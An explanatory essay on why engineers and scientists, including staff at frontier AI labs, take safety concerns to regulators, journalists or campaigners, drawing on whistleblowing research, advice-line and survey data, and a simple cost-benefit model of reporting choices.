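# Why technical staff take safety concerns to outsiders instead of internal channels

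## What does taking a safety concern outside mean?

Engineers, scientists and other technical staff are often the first to see that something their employer builds may be dangerous. They can raise the concern internally, with a manager, a compliance office or the board, or take it outside, to someone the employer does not control, such as a regulator, a journalist, a lawyer or a campaign group. Staff in nuclear power, aerospace and medicine have taken concerns outside for decades. Staff at frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable general AI models, now do it too. In 2023, for example, some of them called Tristan Harris, co-founder of the campaign group Center for Humane Technology.

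Three questions follow: when and why do people go outside, what happens to a technical claim once people who did not make it start repeating it, and what can an employer do so that staff bring such concerns to someone inside who can act on them? The answers matter to employers as well as dissenters, because an alarm can prevent a disaster, or stop sound work if it is mistaken.

### Whistleblowing and the acts that resemble it

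Most research on these questions is about whistleblowing. *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) gave the definition that most researchers still use. Whistleblowing is the disclosure by current or former members of an organisation of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control, to someone who may be able to do something about them. The whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice, so a chief engineer who can halt a launch does not need to blow the whistle. "Illegitimate" has a narrow meaning, which Near and Miceli took from the sociologist Max Weber. A practice is illegitimate if members and society do not accept that the organisation has the authority to engage in it.

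Near and Miceli's definition includes reports to people inside the organisation as well as outside it, partly because nobody had yet studied all the types together, so nobody knew how much they differed. Some earlier scholars counted only complaints to outsiders. Others also counted internal complaints if they went to someone other than the immediate supervisor. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, a guide for companies, calls reports made inside the organisation "internal reporting" and reports to outsiders "external whistle blowing".

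Taking a safety concern outside means telling an outside recipient, which is anyone beyond the employer's control, whether or not a court would call it whistleblowing. An internal channel is any route for raising a concern that stays within the employer.

Leaking overlaps with whistleblowing. A leaker gives non-public information to outsiders, usually reporters and usually anonymously, and the information need not concern wrongdoing. Telling a reporter a launch date is leaking but not whistleblowing, while sending the reporter proof of a faked safety test is both. A rival definition of whistleblowing in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* brings the two much closer, because it centers on releasing non-public information outside normal channels as a moral protest. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) keeps a database of sixteen insider disclosures at AI companies in 2025 and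 2026, most of which reached the public through journalists.

An open letter may reveal nothing confidential. In 2024, as AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter that warned of serious risks from AI and asked for stronger protection for people who speak up. A person who resigns publicly can likewise announce a loss of confidence in an employer without describing any of its practices. Daniel Kokotajlo explained his departure from OpenAI on a public forum, having refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk.

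Authorised contact with an outside evaluator is different because the employer has arranged it. Outside evaluators are independent bodies that test or investigate an AI company's models, with access the company grants. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group to guide the state's lawmakers, notes that evaluators need the developer's permission to assess risks, and calls for clarity about who pays them and what they may disclose. An engineer who answers an evaluator's questions is doing their job. If the engineer also volunteers that the test set-up hides a fault, they have taken a concern outside, even though the meeting was approved. Whether that breaches anything depends on the contract.

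### Exit, voice and loyalty

Much of this research borrows its vocabulary from the economist Albert Hirschman. His book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) described two ways people respond when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Managers can tell from exit that something is wrong, but they need voice to learn the reasons. Voice takes effort, though, and someone has to listen. People who are loyal to an organisation put off leaving and have more reason to try complaining first, and their complaints carry more weight because they could still leave. Near and Miceli class whistleblowing as voice, and they cite Kolarska and Aldrich's distinction between direct voice, an appeal within the organisation, and indirect voice, an appeal to someone outside it. A public resignation is both exit and indirect voice. These terms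 leave open whether going outside is disloyal, since an engineer may feel loyal to the company's stated purpose but not to the managers who currently interpret it.

### A broken rule or a disagreement about risk

Mara, a hypothetical engineer, works at a company that is about to release an AI model. The company's safety policy requires testing whether the model can break into a simulated power-grid network, and adding extra safeguards if it succeeds in at least 20 percent of attempts. The model succeeds in 14 percent, but Mara thinks it is more dangerous than the company believes.

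Suppose Mara has found that the testers used an earlier version of the model, although the policy requires the final one. Her concern is that a rule was broken. Anyone with the test logs could confirm this in an afternoon by comparing the version numbers, even a compliance officer who knows nothing about hacking.

Now suppose the testers used the right version and followed the policy. Mara objects to how the 14 percent is interpreted, because a real attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.14, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.86<sup>10</sup>, or about 78 percent. Mara's manager accepts the arithmetic but says the attempts are not independent, because the model tends to fail in the same way each time and a run of failed break-ins would alert the defenders. Either of them could be right, and nobody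 has broken a rule.

Mara's second complaint is technical dissent, which means disagreeing with an employer's judgement of a technical risk, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Near and Miceli would probably not call it whistleblowing, since they write that members who merely suggest improvements to actions they dislike may be engaged in "some other form of dissidence". Hersh (2001), in *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors*, defines whistleblowing more broadly, to include activities that people believe to be dangerous. The AI lab employees who signed the 2024 letter wanted something broader still. One signatory, Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it later. Someone competent has to assess such an argument.

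The difference affects how far research on whistleblowers applies to people like Mara. Near and Miceli describe whistleblowing as a sequence of four decisions. The observer decides whether the practice is wrongful and then whether to report it; the organisation decides whether to stop the practice and whether to punish the person who reported it. Clear evidence makes the first decision easier, and well-known whistleblowers have mostly had it. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample from public lists of notable cases. Fraud (23 percent) and safety violations (20 percent) were the most common kinds of wrongdoing in the sample, and in at least 90 percent of the cases the whistleblower knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. In the second version, Mara has a forecast of an accident. Famous cases probably overstate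 how much whistleblowers usually know, but knowing about a fraud would still differ from predicting an accident in any sample.

Many laws draw the line in the same place. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that existing protections tend to focus on violations of law, while a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so even Mara's first complaint might go unprotected. LawAI's comments (2025) on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* explain that California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report violations of a law or regulation to a government agency or within the company. According to Bullock and Arnold (2025), this focus on violations of law was the 2024 letter's central complaint about ordinary protections. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, a law firm for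 whistleblowers, argues in Lewis and Vandekerckhove's *Developments in Whistleblowing Research 2015* that the law should also cover disclosures of "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". That would help Mara only if the danger is substantial, and Mara and the manager disagree about whether it is.

Employers have reason to worry about whistleblowing. Somebody has to decide whether to release a model, and a company would struggle to decide anything if every lost argument could restart as a whistleblowing case. Near and Miceli recognised in 1985 that a whistleblower may bring information that improves the organisation but may also weaken the managers' authority to run it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article on AI companies' policies, reports that executives share this fear and also worry that staff would give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.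 Saunders's definitions partly address the second worry by separating trade secrets, which a competitor could use to copy a system, from other confidential matters such as internal discussions.

### Who can do what with a concern

Recipients of a concern can rule on it, investigate it, publish it or pass it on, but few can do all four. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, studied 868 cases from a British advice line and concluded that the categories "internal" and "external" are too coarse, because a line manager differs from a specialist channel and a regulator differs from a journalist.

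| Recipient | What the recipient can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal channels** | | |
| Line manager | Decide matters within the team; pass others up | May have made the judgement in question |
| Senior management | Decide; order an investigation | Relies on what managers below pass up |
| Compliance office or hotline | Investigate whether someone broke a rule | Can seldom overrule a technical judgement |
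| Board or board committee | Decide over management's head | Relies on others for technical analysis |
| **Outside recipients** | | |
| Regulator or prosecutor | Investigate; impose or seek a penalty | Needs a law that applies |
| Professional body | Investigate a member's conduct | Has little power over the employer |
| Outside evaluator | Investigate by testing; sometimes publish | Works with the access the company grants |
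| Legislator | Question the company in public; pass on; propose laws | Cannot decide a single case |
| Journalist | Check and publish | Cannot order a change |
| Campaign group | Publish; pass on | Seldom has access to the evidence |
| Lawyer, trade union or advice line | Advise; pass on | Does not decide the concern |

The table lists several good places to take a concern about a broken rule. The compliance office can check the logs, and so can a regulator if the rule has legal force. The table has no good option for the disagreement about the 14 percent, because the manager made the disputed judgement, the compliance office has no rule to apply, and a regulator may have no law to apply. An evaluator has the skill to run the ten-attempt test, but only with the company's agreement. A journalist or a campaigner can make the dispute public but can't say who is right.

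Research and engineering staff customarily argue out such disputes with colleagues. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to AI firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, notes that concerns less clear-cut than fraud usually go up the organisation through discussion. Formal reporting channels did not grow out of this custom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 75 percent for its speak-up culture and quoted the company's promise that staff can raise concerns about its AI safety framework through "existing concern reporting channels", anonymously if they wish and with protection from retaliation. That covers a breach of the framework well enough, but it leaves unclear who would judge a claim that the company followed the framework and got the risk wrong.

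Some legal models set an order in which employees should approach recipients. Wim Vandekerckhove's has three tiers: the employer, the regulator and the wider public. It helped shape European Union policy, according to a case study for the REF, the British assessment of university research. The Australian scholar A.J. Brown described a version of the model to Canadian legislators, in testimony on openparliament.ca. Brown would protect employees who report any reasonable suspicion internally or to a regulator. Employees who went to unions, civil society organisations or the media would be protected if the earlier recipients had not dealt with the matter adequately, or if there was no safe way to reach them. Technical dissent is hard to fit into this model too. Mara's manager listened, replied and disagreed, and whether that was adequate depends on who was right about the attempts.

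### Intermediaries

An intermediary is an outside recipient who passes a concern on to others instead of deciding it. Rathke (2018), in *Whistles as Loud as their Recipients?*, describes a case from Bottrop, Germany, in which an employee on the commercial side of a pharmacy discovered that the owner was secretly underdosing patients' cancer drugs and went to a lawyer. The lawyer could not stop the owner but immediately filed a complaint with the public prosecutor. Prosecutors and police responded five months later, and the underdosing ended. The employee had supplied detailed expense records and an unopened infusion bag whose contents a laboratory could measure, so the case did not depend on how well the lawyer relayed the employee's account.

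Other concerns come with nothing like the bag, and then the intermediary's choices matter more, including whom to believe. In *Those who listen*, a researcher who heard three accounts of fraud from former employees or clients of financial firms describes treating two as legitimate whistleblowing and dismissing the third. In doing so, the researcher was helping to decide what counts as whistleblowing. Lewis and Vandekerckhove, summarising work by Richard Hyde and Ashley Savage on agencies that share disclosures across borders, warn that sharing makes the link between the person and the information more remote, and that regulators may then take less care to protect the person. The information also still has to reach whoever is best placed to act on it.

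An intermediary may also have its own purposes. A reporter needs a story and a campaign group has a cause, and either can serve the public well while caring about a different part of the concern than the person who raised it. If Mara called a campaigner about the power-grid test, the 78 percent figure would be easy to repeat, but it would be harder to convey that it assumes the attempts are independent. The manager's reply might not come up, since the manager would not be on the call.

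## Do employees go outside first, or only after trying inside?

Mara has already told her manager what she thinks of the power-grid test. If she now calls a campaigner, she will have gone outside after trying inside, as most of the whistleblowers in the larger studies did. Such people use outsiders "instead of" internal channels only in the sense that they have given up on those channels. Estimates of how many people skip their employer altogether range from under a tenth to a half, depending on whom the researchers studied, and nobody seems to have measured it at AI labs.

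### Callers to an advice line

The most detailed evidence comes from Public Concern at Work, a British charity that ran a free advice line for people who had seen wrongdoing at work. Vandekerckhove and Phillips used advisers' notes from 1,000 cases between August 2009 and December 2010 to work out whom each caller had told, in what order, and what happened next. To check that they read the notes the same way, two researchers separately coded 90 of the cases in batches and compared their results, and they agreed completely on the last ten.

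The researchers coded at most four attempts per person. Excluding the 132 cases in which the caller had only intended to raise a concern left 868. The table shows the share of attempts that went to each main recipient. The internal and external totals also include rarer recipients, such as the wrongdoer and the media.

| Recipient | First attempt (868 people) | Second (484) | Third (142) | Fourth (22) |
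|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 52% | 14% | 4% | 0% |
| Higher management | 22% | 33% | 16% | 9% |
| Audit, compliance or hotline | 4% | 10% | 14% | 9% |
| Grievance procedure | 4% | 14% | 25% | 27% |
| **All internal** | **89.6%** | **72.3%** | **59.9%** | **45.5%** |
| Regulator | 4% | 11% | 20% | 18% |
| Other independent body | 2% | 11% | 13% | 18% |
| **All external** | **8.6%** | **23.8%** | **35.9%** | **50.0%** |
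| **Trade union** | **1.7%** | **3.9%** | **4.2%** | **4.5%** |

Nearly nine in ten people started inside, and only four of the 868 started with the media. The figure of 8.6 percent for those who started outside is a little too high, because it seems to include 18 people in a leftover category for customers, funders and colleagues, and telling a colleague doesn't really count as going outside. Without that category, the figure is 6.6 percent.

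The bottom of the table covers only people who made a fourth attempt, so it doesn't mean that half of all whistleblowers end up outside. Most had stopped, or at least stopped calling the advice line, long before that. The 868 people made 252 external attempts between them. If each came from a different person, 29 percent had gone outside by the time the notes end, and the true figure is probably lower. But some will have gone outside later. The charity learned the final outcome in only 62 of the 1,000 cases, according to *Whistleblowing*, an earlier report on the same calls by Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich.

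Vandekerckhove and Phillips conclude that people generally make two or even three internal attempts before going outside. Similarly, in earlier interviews with more than 200 American whistleblowers, Rothschild and Miethe found that people considered outside authorities only after speaking up twice at work. The most common routes in the advice-line data fit less well with two or three attempts. Of the 93 people whose last recorded recipient was a regulator, 18 had gone straight there and another 39 had first made a single attempt with a line manager or higher management. At least 61 percent therefore reached the regulator after one internal attempt or none, so one or two attempts seems a safer summary than two or three.

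Vandekerckhove and Phillips also argue that people look for someone more independent at each step, not just someone outside. A person whose line manager ignores them may try a director, then the audit department, then a regulator. Much of the table fits this, since line managers' share falls sharply while the shares of auditors and regulators grow. The grievance procedure doesn't fit, because its share grows faster than that of any other internal route even though it involves complaining to the employer. Employees usually use it to complain about their own treatment, and they have to prove their case. They seem to turn to it once the employer has started to punish them, so some of what looks like escalation of a safety concern is an employment dispute that grew out of it.

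The callers had reason to keep trying, since only 16 percent thought after their first attempt that their employer was seriously investigating or had stopped the wrongdoing. Most callers did not mention any response from management towards them personally. Of the 331 who did, 29 percent had lost their jobs and 7 percent had received support.

People whose manager fixed the problem had little reason to call the charity, so the sample leans towards cases where raising the concern internally failed. The charity's advice may also have affected the order in which callers approached people. It explained how to raise a concern without losing the protection of British whistleblowing law, and most case files cover more than one conversation, so some callers probably chose their second or third recipient on an adviser's suggestion. Surveys of employees avoid both problems. Vandekerckhove and Phillips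 cite two surveys of Australian public sector workers, which Donkin, Smith and Brown analysed in 2008. In those surveys, 97 percent of whistleblowing started inside the organisation and 90 percent stayed there.

### Famous whistleblowers and people who sued

Of the 30 well-known whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, 15 (50 percent) made their first report to an outsider, and at least 83 percent made their last report to one. As Beri and Baker point out, the advice-line study also found a shift towards outsiders, but a much smaller share of people in that study started there. With 30 cases, chance could easily shift the 50 percent by 18 points in either direction, but even 32 percent is well above the advice-line study's 8.6 percent.

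A small part of the gap comes from counting outsiders as whistleblowers. Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who took on the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, did not work for the organisations they exposed, so they had no internal channel to skip. If both are among the fifteen who went outside first, 13 of the other 28 did so, or 46 percent. The rest of the gap probably has more to do with fame, since someone who persuades a manager to fix a fault rarely becomes famous. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only successful tips and favours famous cases.

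Employers retaliated in 57 percent of these cases if unclear records are counted as no retaliation, and in 67 percent if they are counted as retaliation. Harassment was the most common form, followed by firing. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive. At least 33 percent appeared to have a grudge and at least 27 percent a financial motive, often alongside the moral one. Beri and Baker do not break motives down by where people reported first, so their data can't be used to test an employer's possible suspicion that people who skip internal channels are mostly acting on a grudge.

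American law lets private individuals sue companies that defraud the government and keep part of the money recovered. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, studied 17 such cases that drug companies settled between 2001 and 2009. They identified 42 whistleblowers and interviewed 26, of whom 22 had worked for the company they sued. Eighteen of these, or 82 percent, had first tried to fix the problem internally. One described going to the head of department, then the national sales and marketing directors, then an executive vice president, and eventually the chief executive, the chief medical officer and the president.

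Superiors told four of the 22 employees that the practice was legal, and told twelve to drop the matter and follow instructions. Even then, only six of the 26 had set out to sue on the government's behalf. The others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or had family or friends who encouraged them to file.

These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, and people who have sued their employer have good reason to say they tried everything else first. They also had reason to play down the money. All 26 received a share of the recovery (the median was about $3 million), and all told Kesselheim and colleagues that the prospect of a reward had not motivated them. But the claim to have tried internal channels first is more specific than a claim about motives, and the details some of them gave, such as the list of executives, make it easier to believe.

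Winners of awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, would make a useful comparison. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects with their help, if the penalties exceed $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) does not give the share of winners who had first spoken up at work. Such a share would describe a tiny and unusual group in any case. The SEC gave awards to 48 people that year and received about 27,000 tips, although two prolific individuals sent some 12,000 of them. (The awards mostly concern tips from earlier years, so the two numbers don't give a success rate.)

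The SEC's rules would also affect the figure. Whistleblowers don't have to report internally to qualify for an award, but doing so can increase it, so those with good lawyers have a financial reason to try inside first and keep proof that they did. Occasionally the internal report leads to the regulator's involvement. In July 2024, the SEC announced an award of more than $37 million to someone who had persisted inside the company until the employer investigated and reported the results to the SEC (SEC, 2024).

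### How the same people produce different percentages

The choice of sample can greatly change these numbers. Suppose 1,000 employees at various companies each notice a safety problem, and 600 tell no one, 300 raise it only inside, 60 raise it inside and then outside, and 40 go straight outside.

Some of the employees call an advice line. Researchers who study the calls exclude anyone who hasn't yet raised a concern, as happened with the 132 British callers, and end up with 100 people. Twenty others become famous, all of them from the 100 who went outside at some point, because the public never hears of the rest. A regulator gives awards to ten people, eight of whom had first raised their concerns internally and built up a file of evidence while doing so.

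| What they did | All observers | Advice-line sample | Famous cases | Award winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told no one | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inside only | 300 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Inside, then outside | 60 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Outside first | 40 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| **Share who went outside first** | **4%** | **10%** | **50%** | **20%** |

A researcher who studied the famous cases would find that half of whistleblowers go outside first, while one who studied the award winners would find that 80 percent try inside first. Both would be right about their own sample, but neither would know about the 600 people who kept quiet.

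Now suppose that 80 of the silent 600 send anonymous tips to reporters instead. They never call an advice line, nobody learns their names, and they receive no award, so the three samples don't change. But the number of people who went outside first triples from 40 to 120, and their share of everyone who spoke up rises from 10 percent to 25 percent. Studies like these would miss a large group of anonymous leakers even if they were otherwise sound.

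The percentages are consistent once we account for who each source includes. The Australian surveys and the British advice line both suggest that people who raise a concern usually start with their employer. They are better evidence of this than the famous cases because they include people who never went outside. The interviews with drug company employees show that trying inside first is common even among people who ended up suing. None of these sources measures how many people kept quiet, and the figures for anonymous reports to journalists are especially weak.

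### Why AI labs could be different

Most of the available evidence on AI companies comes from anonymous reports to journalists. AIWI found more than 70 whistleblowing cases in AI and technology and had published 22 of them by March 2026, six with named insiders and 16 anonymous. It lists four of the named cases as internal first, then external: Timnit Gebru and Jack Poulson at Google, Shane Jones at Microsoft, and Lukasz Krupski at Tesla. It lists the other two as external only: Frances Haugen at Facebook, and Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the 2024 letter. But in its newsletter, AIWI describes internal channels as the first step in all six, perhaps because it counts informal conversations there that its case list leaves out. Six cases are too few for a percentage to mean much, and some have little to do with frontier AI. Haugen's disclosures, for example, were about social media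 algorithms.

AIWI lists all 16 anonymous cases as external, as expected for leaks to journalists, but that doesn't show what the insiders did first. In one case, members of xAI's safety team had raised concerns internally about exposure to child sexual abuse material, and the company had not acted. In another, about military use of Anthropic's models, engineers had expressed concern inside the company. AIWI says the internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem in every anonymous case. It did not ask the companies for their side, so this is better read as the insiders' view.

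The larger studies don't transfer easily to AI labs either. Only 1.2 percent of the British callers worked in science and technology, about a dozen people in 1,000. Most callers were also reporting what they believed was wrongdoing, not technical disagreements. Researchers usually discuss technical disagreements with colleagues, so almost anyone at a lab who takes one outside will have mentioned it to someone inside first. Under the advice-line study's rules, Mara's talk with her manager counts as an internal attempt, even though nobody above the manager heard about it. A high share of AI lab employees who go outside could therefore count as having tried inside first, even if hardly anyone uses the formal channels.

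The number of lab employees who tell no one is even less certain. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. This is some evidence that silence is common, but the survey doesn't measure how many people tell no one about a safety concern. The question also covered accuracy and capability, and a person who stays quiet in one meeting may email the manager afterwards.

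A survey by AIWI could eventually provide better evidence. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Coventry University's ethics board has approved it. The core survey takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. The questions cover whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels people use. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through verified routes and includes questions that only someone in the industry should be able to answer.

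AIWI plans to publish a report but does not appear to have done so yet. Unlike collections of cases, the survey can reach people who have never told anyone about a concern, like the 600 in the invented example. But volunteers may differ from their colleagues. Staff who distrust their employer might be more willing to take part, or more afraid to. Unless we know which, it would be hard to use the answers to estimate a rate for all lab employees.

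## What makes an employee choose an outside recipient?

Fear of retaliation, weak evidence and loyalty to colleagues seem to stop some people from reporting wrongdoing. It is much less clear which of them, if any, leads people who do report to choose an outside recipient. Most studies measure only whether people would report, and the few that cover where reports go are either small or show weak effects.

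### What predicts where people report

The largest study of the question, *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019), analysed a 2010 survey of federal employees by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that protects fair treatment in the civil service. Of the 42,020 respondents, 3,770 had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. Of these, 1,764 had reported it to someone who could act, and 1,312 (just over a third) had not reported it. Most of the others had told only friends, family or co-workers.

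Of the 1,764 who reported, 1,405 did so only inside their agency and 359 went to an outside recipient. Because 272 of those 359 also reported inside, 95 percent of all who reported used an internal channel at some point. The survey did not record whether the 272 reported inside or outside first.

Dungan and colleagues grouped the survey questions into fourteen factors and tested how each related to what people said they would do, whether they had reported what they saw, and where they had reported it. The table shows eight of the factors. In the first column of numbers, 0 means no relationship. The other two columns give odds ratios for a one-point rise on the survey's scale, so 1 means no relationship and 1.17 means the odds rise by 17 percent. Bold marks statistically significant results.

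| Factor | Says they would report | Did report | Reported only inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation seems fair | −0.02 | **1.13** | **1.17** |
| Organisation taught staff how to report | 0.00 | 1.00 | **1.12** |
| Understands the role of watchdog agencies | **0.06** | **1.16** | 0.89 |
| Fear of reprisal | **−0.07** | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Wants anonymity and protection | −0.03 | **0.85** | 1.07 |
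| Doubts about proof or seriousness | 0.01 | **0.83** | 1.01 |
| Worry about disloyalty | **−0.19** | **0.88** | 1.05 |
| Concern for others | **0.12** | **1.32** | 0.88 |

Only two of the fourteen factors predicted where people reported. Those who reported were more likely to do so only internally if they thought their organisation was fair, or if they had learned from it how to report and what their rights were. Dungan and colleagues conclude that organisations play a critical role at this stage, but the effects are small. About 80 percent of those who reported did so only internally, and a one-point rise in perceived fairness, on a five-point scale, would increase that to about 82 percent. The two results could also be due to chance. If none of the fourteen factors mattered, two or more would still appear significant roughly 15 percent of the time.

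The survey also provides little evidence about safety. Sixty percent of the observers had seen waste, and only 4 percent had seen their agency tolerate a danger to public health or safety.

**Superiors and friends.** People's willingness to report misconduct depends on who is responsible. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) combined 22 experiments with 4,316 participants, most of whom read about misconduct and rated how likely they would be to report it. Participants were 0.46 standard deviations less willing to report a friend or close colleague than someone more distant, and 0.34 standard deviations less willing to report a superior than a peer. In one experiment, software engineers knew that a project was failing, and their team leader asked them to hide this from senior management. Engineers who were close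 to the leader were 0.61 standard deviations less willing to speak up.

*Whistleblowing in Organizations*, an earlier meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), found that people were more willing to report someone they were close to. It did not separate friendship from rank, which Batolas and colleagues found to have opposite effects. But the experiments Batolas and colleagues combined did not test where people would report. A superior's involvement could send people outside, because the usual internal channel runs through that superior, or it could keep them quiet.

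**Evidence and seriousness.** *Internal vs. external whistleblowers* (Dworkin and Baucus, 1998) compared 33 people whose employers had wrongfully fired them for reporting wrongdoing. Those who had gone outside had stronger evidence, had spent less time at the organisation, and were more likely to change its practices than those who had reported internally. In the federal survey, by contrast, doubts about proof or seriousness made people less likely to report but were almost unrelated to where they reported. Both findings could be true, because people who sue their employer or persuade a regulator to act need good evidence, and may collect much of it after deciding to go outside.

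The evidence on seriousness conflicts too. Siriachenko (2014), in a master's thesis on internal and external channels, notes that Dworkin and Baucus found no link between the type of harm and the choice of channel, although several earlier studies had found that people took more serious or threatening harms outside. The thesis also says that Dworkin and Baucus found no effect of time at the organisation, which contradicts their abstract, so its summary of their study needs some caution. Latan, Chiappetta Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes You a Whistleblower*, used the federal survey to study willingness to report, not choice of channel. They found that seriousness slightly increased willingness (coefficient 0.11) and that a motivation to serve the public increased it more (0.30).

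*Predictors of external whistleblowing* (Sims and Keenan, 1998) found that external reporting was related to informal policies and support from supervisors, but not to formal policies. Contrary to Dworkin and Baucus, it was not related to time at the organisation either. This suggests that employees pay more attention to how managers behave than to written policy. Similarly, *Determinants of whistleblowing intention* (2017), a study of South Korean government employees, found that support from colleagues and the organisation had the largest effects on willingness to report, while perceived protection from retaliation had the smallest.

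In *Where to report wrongdoings*, Jeon (2017) studied public employees who had reported wrongdoing and found that both personal and situational factors predicted which channel they chose. According to Latan and colleagues, Jeon found that education about whistleblowing encouraged people to use both internal and external channels. That fits poorly with the federal survey, in which such education did not affect whether people reported but made those who did slightly more likely to report internally.

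For staff at AI companies, the only guidance here is practical advice. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) suggests they look at how the company has treated people who spoke up before, and whether those who handle reports are independent of management and the legal team. It quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, which advises people to generally avoid internal channels, especially if reports go to company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest.

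**Futility.** None of these studies separately measures how the belief that reporting is futile affects the choice of channel. Calls to the British advice line suggest it matters, since few callers thought their first attempt had worked and the share of attempts made to outsiders grew with each try. But people who try again differ from those who give up, and someone who expects nothing to change may decide that telling a regulator is as pointless as telling a manager.

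### What people say they would do

Lee et al., in *A Psychological Process of Bureaucratic Whistleblowing*, point out that most research uses people's stated intentions to infer whether they would actually report. Intentions are easier to study because few employees have seen serious wrongdoing and companies are reluctant to help researchers find those who have. But intentions and behaviour do not always have the same predictors. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people, and found that characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were more closely related to intentions than to actual whistleblowing.

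There are ordinary reasons to expect this. People who answer questions about their values and intentions in one sitting tend to make the answers consistent. Real decisions also depend on things the questionnaire leaves out, such as whether the observer has a copy of the test logs. And a hypothetical question usually makes the wrongdoing clear, while real observers often aren't sure what they have seen. In the federal survey, doubts about proof or seriousness were unrelated to what people said they would do, but a one-point rise in such doubts reduced by 17 percent the odds that they had actually reported.

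*Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) compared real and hypothetical reporting decisions in a single survey of 1,416 employees of companies in China, Germany and Russia. Those who had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their current company said whether they had reported it. The rest imagined such a case and rated how likely they would be to report it, from 1 to 5. With a real report scored as 5 and silence as 1, real decisions averaged 2.70, meaning a little over 40 percent of people had reported, and hypothetical ones averaged 3.35.

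Fear of retaliation seemed to matter four times as much in real decisions as in hypothetical ones, with a one-point rise in fear lowering the score by 0.32 instead of 0.08. Oelrich concludes that people underestimate how much fear will affect them. This is the opposite of Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's pattern, at least for fear.

The fourfold difference is partly a result of the scoring, though. Real decisions could only score 1 or 5, so they were more spread out than the hypothetical answers, which makes any effect on them look bigger. After adjusting for the spread, fear is still a little over twice as important in real decisions as in hypothetical ones. Oelrich also compared the real decisions with hypothetical answers only from people who said they were "very likely" or "very unlikely" to report, so that both groups had two possible answers. The difference then almost disappeared (−0.40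 for real decisions and −0.35 for hypothetical ones). I would therefore put more trust in the finding that people report less often than they expect than in the finding that they underestimate fear.

The federal survey found no relationship between fear and actual reporting, perhaps because it asked how much fear would affect people if they saw something to report tomorrow, whereas Oelrich asked what they had feared at the time. Someone who reported last year and suffered for it might well answer "a great deal" to the federal question, which would hide some of fear's deterrent effect. Oelrich's question could exaggerate that effect, since people who kept quiet may remember being more afraid than they were. It also mixes fear with futility, because one of its three items is about whether people feared that nobody would investigate the case thoroughly.

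### A simple model of the choice

A cost-benefit model can show how these factors might combine. Suppose an employee can report inside, go outside or say nothing. Let *V* be the value the employee places on getting the problem fixed, *p* the chance that a report gets it fixed, and *c* the personal cost of making the report. Saying nothing is worth zero. The employee goes outside if

*p*<sub>out</sub> × *V* − *c*<sub>out</sub>

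is greater than both *p*<sub>in</sub> × *V* − *c*<sub>in</sub> and zero. The numbers below are invented, with *V* = 100 throughout.

| Situation | Value of reporting inside | Value of going outside | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel sometimes works | 0.10 × 100 − 5 = 5 | 0.40 × 100 − 38 = 2 | Inside |
| Employee loses faith in it | 0.02 × 100 − 5 = −3 | 0.40 × 100 − 38 = 2 | Outside |
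| An intermediary also shields the source | 0.02 × 100 − 5 = −3 | 0.40 × 100 − 20 = 20 | Outside |

At first the employee reports inside, even though an outside recipient is four times as likely to get the problem fixed, because going outside is a much greater burden. When the chance of an internal fix falls to 2 percent, going outside becomes the better choice, but only narrowly. If the burden were 45 instead of 38, going outside would have a value of −5, and the employee would say nothing. An employee who thinks internal reporting is futile may therefore stay silent just as easily as go outside.

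The intermediary's protection makes a much bigger difference. To match going outside, the internal channel needs a 25 percent chance of success if the intermediary protects its sources, but only a 7 percent chance if it doesn't. An intermediary that protects its sources well could therefore attract employees whose internal channel works reasonably often, as well as those who have given up on it.

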